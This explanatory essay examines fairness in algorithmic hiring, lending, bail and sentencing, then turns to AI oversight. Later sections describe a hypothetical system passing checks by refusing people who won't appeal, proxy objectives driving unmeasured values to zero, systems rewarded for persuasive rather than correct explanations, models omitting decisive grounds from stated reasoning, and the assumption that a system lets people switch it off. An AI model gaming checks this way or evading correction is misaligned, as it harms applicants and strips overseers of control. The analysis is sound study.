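- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of 20 other applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women it rejected, the true ratio is (45/120)/0.5 = 0.75. If they were all women it selected, the ratio is 1.08. On assumptions this extreme, 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8. On a more realistic assumption about who was missing, 28% could.
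- About one in six reports relied on test data instead of real applicants, and in some of these the auditors had generated the scores at random. Such an audit says nothing about the tool.
- Auditors may pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few of its own applicants or none. They may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often excluded Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

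The city has done little to enforce the law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The agency responsible now has a new commissioner, more money and a more aggressive approach, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), though it isn't yet clear how much it will focus on hiring tools. The law may still have had some effect. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided the tools because of it, which helps applicants only if what those employers use instead is fairer.

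*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that European law requires the largest online platforms to have an independent audit every year, while the AI Act mostly lets the makers and users of high-risk systems check themselves. Audit reports don't always become public.

### Auditing a whole hiring process

A New York audit covers the tool but not the people who use it. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed an entire process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, where staff search a commercial database and draw up shortlists for employers. She runs an auditing firm, so she has an interest in showing that thorough audits are worthwhile, but her data are extensive, covering about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022.

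Men and women fared almost identically overall, but the impact ratio for women was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. An auditor who looked only at the overall results would have missed both disparities. The gap between men and women in shortlisting also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit from 2017 would have been out of date by 2022.

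People aged 55 and over did not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce. An impact ratio can't reveal this because it compares only people who are in the process. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the candidates' ages with official labour statistics.

Even this audit could not show why the gaps arose. Nearly a quarter of the records lacked the candidate's gender, and none included qualifications or experience, so some of the differences may reflect who was suited to which job. The database's owner kept its matching method secret from the agency as well as the auditor. The agency doesn't systematically record what happens to candidates after it sends a shortlist to an employer, so it can't check whether the people it left out were worth interviewing.

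## If the facts are true and the procedure fair, is anyone wronged?

Galdón-Clavell's audit found that Barcelona's employment agency shortlisted women aged 46 to 55 less often than men. If every record was accurate and the staff applied the same rule to everyone, the audit can't settle whether the agency wronged any of these women. That depends on whether properly following a fair procedure is enough to make the result fair.

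### A cake, a trial and a bet

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes procedures that guarantee a just result from those that do not. When several people want equal shares of a cake, one can cut it and take the last slice. An uneven cut would leave the cutter with the smallest piece, so the cutter makes the slices equal. Rawls calls this *perfect procedural justice* because people know in advance what result would be just and have a procedure that is sure to produce it.

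A criminal trial is an example of *imperfect procedural justice*. The just result is again clear in advance, since a court should convict only the guilty, but no rules of evidence can guarantee it. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent man. Rawls calls that an injustice even though it "springs from no human fault".

Fair bets are an example of *pure procedural justice*. No prior standard determines how much money each gambler should end up with, so any outcome is fair if the odds were fair, everyone joined freely and nobody cheated. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, explains that in such cases the procedure makes the result just, whereas a trial is a good procedure only because of the results it tends to produce. Checking the procedure is therefore enough to establish whether a bet's outcome was fair, but not whether a verdict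 was.

Loan and bail decisions resemble the trial. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. A judge deciding on bail wants to jail only defendants who would flee or commit crimes before trial. In both cases, the result can be judged by a standard that doesn't depend on the procedure, and no procedure always meets that standard.

But a mistake isn't always an injustice. A wrongful conviction is unjust because an innocent defendant has a right not to be punished. Nora has no such right to an $18,000 loan. If she would have repaid it, the bank made a mistake, but whether it also treated her unjustly depends on what banks owe applicants. Someone awaiting trial has a stronger claim than Nora, because the law presumes him innocent and jail takes away his freedom.

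Some lending decisions could be more like a bet. If a bank had money for 50 loans and 100 equally good applicants, it could draw lots, and the losers would have little reason to complain. If 40 of 100 equally accurate models approved Nora and the bank happened to use one that didn't, it might argue that she has little reason to complain either. On Rawls's account, she could reply that a fair procedure makes a result fair only if people actually carry it out, and that the bank held no lottery if it picked one model for convenience and has used it ever since.

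Rawls also requires the surrounding institutions to be just. He was writing about how a whole society distributes income and opportunity, not about individual decisions. Still, the condition matters for loan decisions, because applicants' incomes and credit histories partly reflect how other people have treated them.

### The case for a neutral rule

A bank can reply that it didn't cause those injustices, since it didn't underpay anyone or run bad schools, and that it has to choose borrowers somehow. The risk of default is relevant to a loan, and a single cut-off gives two people with the same risk the same answer, whatever their race. If the bank made exceptions, it would have to refuse safer applicants or charge other customers more, and those people did nothing wrong either. Borrowers who default can also end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. On this view, which US agencies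 have recently moved towards, unequal results may show that a society has a problem, but governments are responsible for fixing it.

The argument is strongest when the bank predicts the right thing and predicts it accurately. A defender of neutral rules can still condemn the care algorithm simply because it predicts the wrong thing.

Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, agrees that changing the rule achieves little. She considers removing inputs that correlate with race, or adjusting an algorithm to equalize its predictions, superficial at best. In her view the inequality comes from prediction itself, because if the past was unequal, a good prediction of the future will be unequal too, whether a computer or a judge makes it. She still wants courts to respond to high risk with support rather than jail wherever they can.

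### Compounding an injustice

In one case from Hellman (2020), *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Amy's partner abuses her, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. A life insurer that sets accurate prices will therefore charge her more. Hellman thinks the insurer has a moral reason not to, because it would be treating the abuse as a reason to charge Amy more and adding a financial harm to the harm she has already suffered. Hellman calls this *compounding* an injustice.

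The insurer acts on the injustice itself, but Hellman extends the idea to people who act on its immediate effects. An employer compounds an injustice by rejecting Aliyah because she lacks skills that her unfairly underfunded school didn't teach. The employer is right about her skills, so more accurate data wouldn't help her. A lender may not be able to avoid the problem by changing its inputs. In another of Hellman's cases, Darnell's salary is low because employers have discriminated against him. The lender could use his credit history, health and marital status instead, but the same discrimination may have damaged all of those.

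Hellman accepts that other reasons can outweigh this one. She suggests that it may help only job applicants who fall just short of their competitors. She thinks it is decisive for Amy, though, and acting on it could be affordable. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and charges 980 of them $300 a year and the other 20, who are abuse victims, $600. It could collect the same total by charging everyone $306. But a rival could still offer the 980 customers $300, so Hellman thinks it may take a law to stop insurers from charging victims more. Many US states have such a law.

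It is harder to say why injustice should matter more than bad luck. Hellman imagines Brett, who grew up in a family of criminals and is now asking for parole. Statistics show that people from such families reoffend more often. If the parole board should disregard his family, that may be because it is wrong to make any misfortune worse, whatever its cause. Hellman leaves this possibility open, but accepting it would extend her principle to almost every disadvantage a lender might see.

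A lender also can't know whether discrimination caused a particular applicant's poor credit. Hellman answers that people must always act on their best evidence, and that the reason to hesitate is weaker when an injustice is less likely. But when a bank has thousands of applicants, its best evidence will often be about groups. If it acted on that evidence, it would make allowances for some people who had suffered no discrimination. It would again be judging individuals by group statistics, though now in their favour. Hellman gives lenders a reason to hesitate before refusing Darnell, but she doesn't show that refusing him is wrong when his risk of default really is high.

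### Treatment as an individual

Another objection would apply even in a society with no history of injustice. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, quotes Ronald Dworkin's view that detaining someone on a prediction, however accurate, "denies his claim to equal respect as an individual." A risk score is based on how often other people with similar records did the thing being predicted, and the person being scored may be different.

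The simplest version of this objection is that decisions should fit the person more closely. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that people are owed this. As Jorgensen reports, he points out that closer tailoring can leave people worse off and conflicts with applying general laws equally to everyone. A program with a hundred inputs already tailors its results more closely than most sentencing rules do. It is also impossible to avoid statistics altogether. An employer who trusts a good reference relies on how people with good references have usually turned out.

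Benjamin Eidelson's version, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), allows people to use statistics about groups, but they must also give reasonable weight to evidence of how someone has shaped her own life, and must not treat her choices as if her group membership determined them. On this account, Nora has a good complaint if she offers her delivery contracts to explain why she moved house and the bank won't look at them. Her complaint is much weaker if the bank considers them and still thinks she is too risky.

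Jorgensen reads the right as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. In her view, the state may in principle use predictions, but only if they are based on facts that people know about in advance and can control. Otherwise some people bear burdens because of crimes that others committed. This condition rules out the most common uses of risk tools in bail decisions, because they rely on facts people didn't choose or on signs of poverty. She thinks such tools might be acceptable for white-collar crime.

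### The gatecrasher

*The Probable and the Provable* (Cohen, 1977) describes an invented case in which judging someone by statistics seems plainly unjust. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a spectator called A paid or climbed over the fence. The organisers sue him for the admission price. In a civil case they need only show that their claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that A didn't pay is 501/1,000, or 50.1%. So A should apparently lose, and by the same reasoning so should every other spectator. If the organisers sued them all, they would collect 1,000 admission fees on top of the 499 they already have.

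A court would make fewer mistakes by holding all 1,000 people liable (499) than by holding nobody liable (501), so the number of mistakes doesn't explain what is wrong with holding them all liable. The problem also remains when the odds are stronger. Ross's *Recent work on the proof paradox* describes a riot in which 100 people each carry a television out of a shop and only one of them has paid. The police stop Joel, who is carrying one of the televisions. The odds are 99 to 1 that he didn't pay, but many people think a court shouldn't convict him on that alone.

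Cohen concluded that legal proof isn't a matter of mathematical probability. If it were, the two sides' chances would have to add up to 100%, as if they were dividing a fixed amount of merit. He thought courts should ask how strong a case each side has made, and the organisers have made almost no case against A in particular. Ross surveys later explanations, including those by Judith Jarvis Thomson, by Martin Smith, and by David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher. The table applies four of these ideas to predictions.

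| Explanation | What is wrong in A's case | Does it apply to predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Cause (Thomson) | Nothing A did produced the evidence against him | Partly: a future default can't have caused today's file, but a falling income could cause both |
| Sensitivity (Enoch and colleagues) | The evidence would be the same if A had paid | It depends on the input: Nora would have moved house whether or not she was going to default |
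| Normal support (Smith) | If A turned out to have paid, nobody would need a special explanation | Yes: nobody needs a special explanation when a high-risk defendant comes to court |
| Incentives (Enoch and colleagues) | A has no reason to pay if he will be liable anyway | Yes, for facts that people can't change, such as age at first arrest |

Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, use Smith's idea against the COMPAS scores in Loomis's case. They answer the objection that every prediction relies on statistics with the example of a mother who testifies that her son has been taking harder drugs for years and getting into more trouble with the police. If the son then stopped offending, people would want to know what had changed, perhaps a new relationship or a religious conversion, whereas there would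 be nothing to explain if someone with a high COMPAS score stopped offending.

This distinction is weaker than it seems. The mother's evidence is persuasive partly because people have a rough statistical sense of how such stories usually end. A program could also use rising drug use and recent arrests as inputs. Schmidt and colleagues also accept that evidence about an individual may be unreliable. A court that insisted on it could jail more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

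A verdict also differs from a loan decision in what it claims about the person. A court that rules against A treats him as someone who didn't pay. A bank that scores Nora at 23% judges only that she is riskier than it will accept, which can be true even if she goes on to repay. The gatecrasher case is therefore a weak argument against credit scores, but a better one against jailing people on predictions, because they lose their freedom, as a convicted person would, for something they haven't done.

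Slobogin (2024) would reduce this problem in sentencing by basing the range of punishments on the crime. The state would have to release an offender at the low end of that range unless a statistical tool found a high risk of violent crime. A prediction could then never raise the punishment above what the crime deserved. That safeguard isn't available for bail, because the court hasn't convicted the defendant.

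Some philosophers reject the usual verdict on such cases. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects that real lawsuits start from a particular alleged act, which Cohen's example leaves vague. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, argues that courts should sometimes impose liability on statistics alone, because refusing can be a serious injustice to the victim. Some American courts have done so when people harmed by a drug couldn't tell which company had made their pills, dividing the liability among the manufacturers by market share.

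### Against predicting what people will do

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to a whole class of systems, those that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They call this *predictive optimization*. COMPAS fits the definition, but Robodebt doesn't, because it applied fixed arithmetic to past income.

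Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that abolishes the minimum driving age and licenses anyone whom a model predicts to be a safe driver. Accidents fall at first. But the model is more likely to predict that people from wealthy neighbourhoods will be safe drivers, so some families move there to get a licence. Teenagers who pass start to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks, while those who fail can't find out why. Most people would prefer an age limit, even though it is crude. Wang and colleagues argue that lending, hiring and bail have the same problems, but that people have got used to them there.

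Several of their seven objections concern faults already seen in the care algorithm and COMPAS, such as a badly chosen target and error rates that differ between groups. Their most distinctive objection is that even a correct prediction may not show what to do. A college might correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because she is failing and the other because she is moving to another city. Tutoring would help only the first. The decision can also change the outcome. For example, a high bail amount can make someone more likely to reoffend.

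People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. A proposed score for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would gain the most years of life from a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to let their kidneys fail while they were still young. And if a company gives people a proper way to contest its decisions, it loses much of the saving that made automation attractive.

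Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show how they avoid these flaws. They examined eight systems, including COMPAS and the care algorithm, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in each one. Some of that evidence is circumstantial, often because companies disclose so little, so the pattern is less firm than it sounds. Better engineering can also fix some flaws. They cite Epic's first sepsis model as a failure, but the second version did much better.

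### Are judges any better?

If courts stopped using risk scores, judges would still have to predict who will come back for trial. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared an algorithm with judges in New York City, using records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. By "crime" they mainly mean failing to appear in court, the only risk New York law allowed judges to consider. In their simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

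Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, so the researchers used differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge jails 10 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge jails 25 of 100 similar ones. The algorithm picks the 15 who look riskiest among the 90 people the lenient judge released. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can compare the remaining 75 with the 75 whom the strict judge released. The headline figures still assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. If judges noticed danger signs that were not in the records, the true gains would be smaller.

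The judges' problem was partly inconsistency. In an earlier version of the study, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) report that judges seemed to treat irrelevant details as informative. Jens Ludwig and Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, later described judges who treat similar defendants differently from one day to the next. This weakens Wang and colleagues' case if the only alternative is a judge's intuition. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which untrained volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, with 62% accuracy against 65%. But *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* found that algorithms did better than people on other data, especially when the people, like judges, weren't told immediately after each guess whether they had been right.

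The comparison with judges does not answer the moral objection. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and about 56% of those released missed a court date. If the rest of that 1% were similar, jailing them all would mean that about 44 of every 100 people jailed would have turned up if released. Courts can also reduce missed dates without predicting who will miss them. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that text-message reminders cut missed appearances by about a fifth among New Yorkers with summonses for minor offences.

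The simulated gains also depend on judges following the algorithm, and real judges often don't. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million cases and found only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial rose slightly, and racial disparities in detention didn't change. The economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky defendants with the same risk scores and found that recommending leniency made judges more lenient in borderline cases. The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant, but it may have protected judges from blame if the release went badly.

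Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found something similar when judges in Virginia used risk scores in sentencing. Sentences got longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, but reoffending did not clearly fall. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. As predictions, those decisions were mistakes. But the judges may have thought that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and a risk score doesn't measure what someone deserves.

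## Could a more capable system meet every checkable requirement and still decide badly?

A program that chose sentences to minimise predicted reoffending would have no basis for the leniency that the Virginia judges showed young defendants. It could use accurate records, stay within the legal sentencing ranges and reduce crime, and still punish a 19-year-old more than he deserves.

Accurate records and lawful sentencing ranges are *checkable requirements*, conditions that a reviewer can confirm without redoing the system's judgment. Some people argue that meeting such requirements tells us less about a system as it becomes more capable. The argument has four steps:

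1. Checks cover only part of what makes a decision good.
2. Many ways of deciding pass the same checks, and some of them are bad.
3. Developers who select a system for passing the checks don't thereby select it for anything the checks leave out.
4. A more capable system can find more ways to pass, including some that its reviewers never thought of.

So a more capable system could pass every check and still decide badly. Whether it would is a separate question.

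Earlier cases support the first three steps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) adds a comparison with contracts, which usually leave something out, such as what the buyer of a pea crop owes if the peas are rotten. Höltgen and Oliver's three models passed the same calibration check but approved very different numbers of applicants. Developers selected the care algorithm for predicting cost, and it was much worse at finding the sickest patients.

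An invented example illustrates the fourth step. An agency decides who needs home care, and its system earns a higher rating for spending less. The agency allows at most 20 successful appeals for every 1,000 people who need care. Half of those people would appeal against a refusal and win, and the other half would not appeal. A system that can't tell the two groups apart can wrongly refuse about 40 people, because about 20 of them will appeal. A system that can predict who will appeal can wrongly refuse 520 people within the same limit, by refusing all 500 who won't appeal and 20 who will.

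Nobody has to instruct the second system to target people who don't appeal, because refusing them is the easiest way to meet the checkable requirements. Its files are accurate and its letters go out on time. Assessing need takes judgment, so no single refusal clearly breaks a rule.

### What happens to the things nobody measures

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this worry mathematically. They describe the state of the world, *s*, by a list of features. People want more of every feature, so the value of a state, *U*(*s*), rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if a constraint function, *C*(*s*), which also rises with each feature, is no more than zero. Every feature has a lowest possible value. The system has a *measured objective*, the quantity that its developers train or reward it to increase, which depends on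 only some of the features.

They prove that if the system maximises its objective and settles at some state, every omitted feature is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured feature. That would increase the objective, so the objective couldn't have been at its maximum. The proof doesn't require the system to be malicious or mistaken about the facts.

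One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the site's value to them is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, and none of the numbers can fall below zero. The owners measure only revenue and engagement. The starting values below are invented.

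| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The measured features improve throughout, but the total rises and then falls. A system too weak to get past the middle row would have served the owners best. Someone who tested the site early would have had good evidence that the objective worked.

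Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the eventual loss can be as large as you like if a condition called *compactness* holds and some omitted feature can fall far enough. This much stronger claim has drawn a careful objection.

### When does maximising the wrong thing do harm?

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example. (Both papers call the measured objective a "proxy", which has nothing to do with proxies for race or sex.) Let *x* be happiness and *y* be beauty, neither of which can fall below zero. True value is *x* + *y*, and the possible states are those where

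2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the system measures only *x*, it ends with *y* at zero. Since 2⁰ is 1, that leaves 19 for 2ˣ, so *x* and the total are both about 4.25.

Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting point. Value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). So a system with a badly incomplete objective can still be an improvement if what it replaces is bad enough. Automated decisions usually replace decisions by officials, and those of judges who treat similar defendants differently from one day to the next may be closer to (2, 2) than to (3, 3).

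Even from (2, 2), though, the system loses value in a way the final total doesn't show. The starting state uses only 8 of the 20 units, so the system can first raise *x* to 4 without changing *y*, which brings the total to 6. After that it has to give up beauty for happiness, and the total drops to 4.25. Comparing only the start and the end would show a small gain and miss the larger one that the system reached and then gave up.

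Neth has two objections to compactness. The condition roughly means that, for any fixed level of value, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. The first objection is that compactness is too weak to guarantee harm. The example meets the condition wherever it starts, yet starting from (2, 2) leads to no overall harm, because *y* can't fall below zero. The second is that compactness is too strong, because it rules out any measure of value that has a lower bound. For example, 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)) always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every state exactly as *x* + *y* does. Compactness fails for this measure, but maximising *x* from (3, 3) still reduces value from 0.998 to 0.986.

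Neth puts two other conditions in its place:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the measured objective then can't reach a best state.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the measured objective then ends in a loss compared with today.

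Minimal Balance holds in the example from either starting point. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2), which matches the results. These conditions are more plausible than compactness, and they require only a ranking of states, or even just a best state. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Given that the system will drive omitted features to their minimum, the condition adds only that this would be worse than what people have now. Whether it would be worse is a factual question about each institution and can't be settled mathematically.

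The model also describes only the long run, and it lets the system trade any feature for any other, which a welfare agency's software can't do. A check is also normally a limit rather than something to maximise. If a rule in Neth's example requires *y* to be at least 2, the system stops at (4, 2), where the total is 6. Checks therefore help even if the system gives people only what the rule requires, but a feature that nobody can check has no such limit.

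### Institutions that get what they measure

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied a similar idea to society. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because there is no quick way to score the result. Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects it to favour goals that are easy to measure.

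The economist Robin Hanson quotes some of Christiano's examples in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* Companies pursuing profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to have an impact get advisers who merely convince them that they are having one. Police forces drive down complaints and create "a false sense of security". People notice such failures at first and improve the measures. But Christiano expects the fixes to become too complex for people to work out unaided, so that they too depend on automated trial and error aimed at something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they would be getting richer for a while.

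Something like the police example has already happened without AI. In 1998 Los Angeles made police officers more accountable for complaints from the public. The economist Canice Prendergast found that officers responded by withdrawing from police work, a practice they called "drive and wave". By 2002 the ratio of arrests to crimes had fallen 40%. The city relaxed its oversight late that year, and by 2006 the ratio had recovered.

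Officers were more inclined to respond to burglaries and assaults, which victims usually report to a station, leaving a record. Narcotics arrests, which often depend on what an officer happens to see, fell 44% between 1998 and 2001, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Losing some of those arrests may have done no harm, but ProMarket also describes a rise in homicides, which is much harder to defend. The case supports Christiano's account of how measures fail, but not his prediction that people will lose the ability to correct them, since Los Angeles changed course within five years.

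Hanson objects that economists have studied such problems for decades, calling them *agency* problems. An agent is someone paid to act for another person, the principal, and may take advantage of what the principal can't see. Economic models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses. Hanson knows of no finding that smarter agents are worse agents, other things being equal. For example, he suspects that a twelve-year-old king would do better with clever advisers.

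Christiano replied that these models assume a perfectly rational principal too. Someone who can't follow an adviser's reasoning is in much the same position as someone who can't see what the adviser does. He also thought the young king's troubles would begin when the neighbouring kingdom got cleverer advisers, because the king would then have to hand more decisions to his own advisers to keep up. Hanson answered that some models include principals of limited rationality, and that those models don't show huge losses either. But there are very few of them, so they are weak evidence about systems far more capable than the people they serve. Hanson agrees that hidden actions and noisy results make agents harder to manage, but he and Christiano disagree about whether greater intelligence brings more of either.

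Christiano has since said that he expects people to be richer in absolute terms, unless there is conflict, and to lose mainly their share of influence over the future. Such a world might treat loan applicants rather well, so his account is less relevant to Nora than it first appears. Ben Garfinkel, who also studies AI risk, has raised the broader doubt that societies have pursued more and more measured targets since the industrial revolution, with increasing effort, and life has kept getting better.

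### Better judgment and later outcomes

A more capable system might also decide better. It might have enough medical knowledge to reject the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia, or prompt Nora to explain why she moved. Greater capability is a good remedy for harms that come from ignorance, which include many of the worst cases so far. A system that understood casual work would not have averaged Mia's income unless somebody had rewarded it for finding debts.

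But greater capability doesn't prevent harms that come from the objective. The home-care system that refuses people who won't appeal may understand their needs well. Its developers could try to reward good judgment directly, but they would need a way to recognise it, and whatever test they used would become part of the measured objective.

Checks can also include what happens after a decision. Suppose the system also rightly refused 1,000 people who don't need care, and the home-care agency has doctors re-examine 50 refusals picked at random. The doctors would find about 17 mistakes, compared with about two for the less capable system. This difference did not show up at all in the appeal figures, but an inexpensive test reveals it because a doctor can see today whether someone needs help getting out of bed.

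The results of many decisions are harder to check. An agency that takes a child from her parents may wait twenty years to learn how her life went, and by then it will have replaced its software several times. It will never learn how her life would have gone if she had stayed at home.

| Harm | When the error shows | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital sends home pneumonia patients with asthma | Within days or weeks | Better judgment, or a count of deaths after the change |
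| An agency refuses people who won't appeal | As soon as someone re-examines refusals, but never in the appeal figures | Random re-examination |
| A bank refuses people who would have repaid | Never, unless it approves some at random | Better judgment, or random approvals |
| An agency removes a child who would have been safe at home | Perhaps after decades, and never for certain | Better judgment, which is hard to confirm |
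| A court punishes people more than they deserve | No outcome shows it | Public argument and a change in the law |

Later outcomes are therefore a strong answer for harms that are quick and visible. For slow or invisible ones, people have to rely on the system's judgment, and that is where they have the least evidence about it. (Even where outcomes exist, a rarely wrong model takes many of them to check.)

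### Changing the requirements

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can still benefit from a measured objective if they revise it as things change. At regular intervals, a person checks the state of the world and chooses the features where a small increase would add the most value for the resources used. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a small increase in *x* uses four times as many resources as the same increase in *y*, because 2⁴ is four times 2². The person should therefore switch the objective from *x* to *y*. Value is sure to rise if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. If the system can also hold every feature outside the objective steady, a version of this method reaches the best possible state.

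Neth points out that this requires people to measure any feature when its turn comes, and to know how much each one matters. If they could do that, they would hardly need a simplified objective. A more modest strategy is to stop the system whenever things get worse and then try a better objective. People then need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to tell when effects are delayed or when something else, such as a recession, is also making things worse. This strategy also assumes that the system lets people switch it off.

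Revision works well when the error is absurd. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to choose his diet, with an optimisation method he had invented. The answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. The errors did no harm because Dantzig could see them before he ate anything.

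Robodebt used far simpler arithmetic but was much harder to stop. The government kept averaging incomes for years after a tribunal had begun to reject the practice. Correcting a system requires someone who sees the error and has the power and motive to act on it.

It also needs people to keep pace. Programmers already struggle to check AI-written code line by line, and MIT Sloan reports that the code often ships anyway. The economic paper behind that report, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treats people's capacity to verify as the limit on how much they can safely hand over. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, summarises its conclusion as a shift of human effort from doing the work to monitoring it. The market alone may not produce that shift, because a company that skips the monitoring keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

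### Disagreeing with a better judge

Suppose a reviewer reads a decision and thinks it is wrong. If the system is usually a better judge than the reviewer, the mistake is probably the reviewer's. Say the system is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%, the answer is always yes or no, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the chance that it is the system is:

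(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

If the system is right 99% of the time, the chance that the reviewer is right when the two disagree falls to 4%. A reviewer who overruled the system at every disagreement would then introduce about 25 errors for each one corrected. This makes it hard to rely on human review to catch a capable system's mistakes.

The calculation assumes that the system is right 95% of the time about cases like the one in dispute. It might be right that often overall, but only half the time about self-employed people who move for work. In a disagreement about one of them, the chance that the system is wrong rises to 80%, and the reviewer's decision should usually stand. A single disagreement can't show which figure applies. A hundred disagreements that all concern people who move for work would be a good reason to investigate, as long as somebody can find out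 who was right.

Nobody can calculate the 95% for decisions that have no outcome to check. A system's past success at predicting missed court dates also doesn't show that it can judge how much punishment a 19-year-old deserves. A judge who disagrees with the system about the punishment has no reason to defer to it just because it predicts better.

Reviewers also cannot always trust an explanation because it persuades them. If developers reward a system for explanations that reviewers accept, they reward it for being convincing as well as for being right. Someone who can test an answer can easily check whether a convincing explanation is right, but this is very hard to do when the question is moral.

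As Christiano describes the choice, people can approve a decision they don't understand and see how it turns out, or they can refuse and permanently give up whatever good decisions lie beyond their understanding. Competition favours approval, because a bank or a government that refuses may fall behind one that doesn't. Approving a few such decisions as an experiment is reasonable for small loans, where mistakes lose little money and show up within a year or two, but it is a poor way to find out whether a system should take children from their parents.

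## Do current AI systems decide on grounds that reviewers cannot see?

Employers increasingly use *language models*, programs trained on large amounts of text, to screen job applicants. Such a model can write out its reasoning before it decides, which gives a reviewer more information than a score alone. But the reasoning may leave out something that changed the decision, and if the reasons it does give are true and relevant, the reviewer will find nothing to object to.

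### Two versions of one application

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such omissions in seven models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models played recruiters, loan officers and university admissions officers, with 1,336 to 2,500 applications for each task. A separate AI model read 30 applications per task and suggested features that might sway a decision, such as religion or writing style. For each feature, another model wrote two versions of an application that differed, as far as possible, only in that feature. The tested model then decided on both versions and gave its reasons.

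Only the pairs in which the decision changes are informative. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the first version, and *c* the number in which it approves only the second. If the feature has no effect, *b* and *c* should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A result above 3.8 would arise by chance less than one time in 20. But someone who tests 100 features should expect about five such results by chance, so the researchers divided the one-in-20 limit by the number of features. With 100 features, a result has to exceed about 12.

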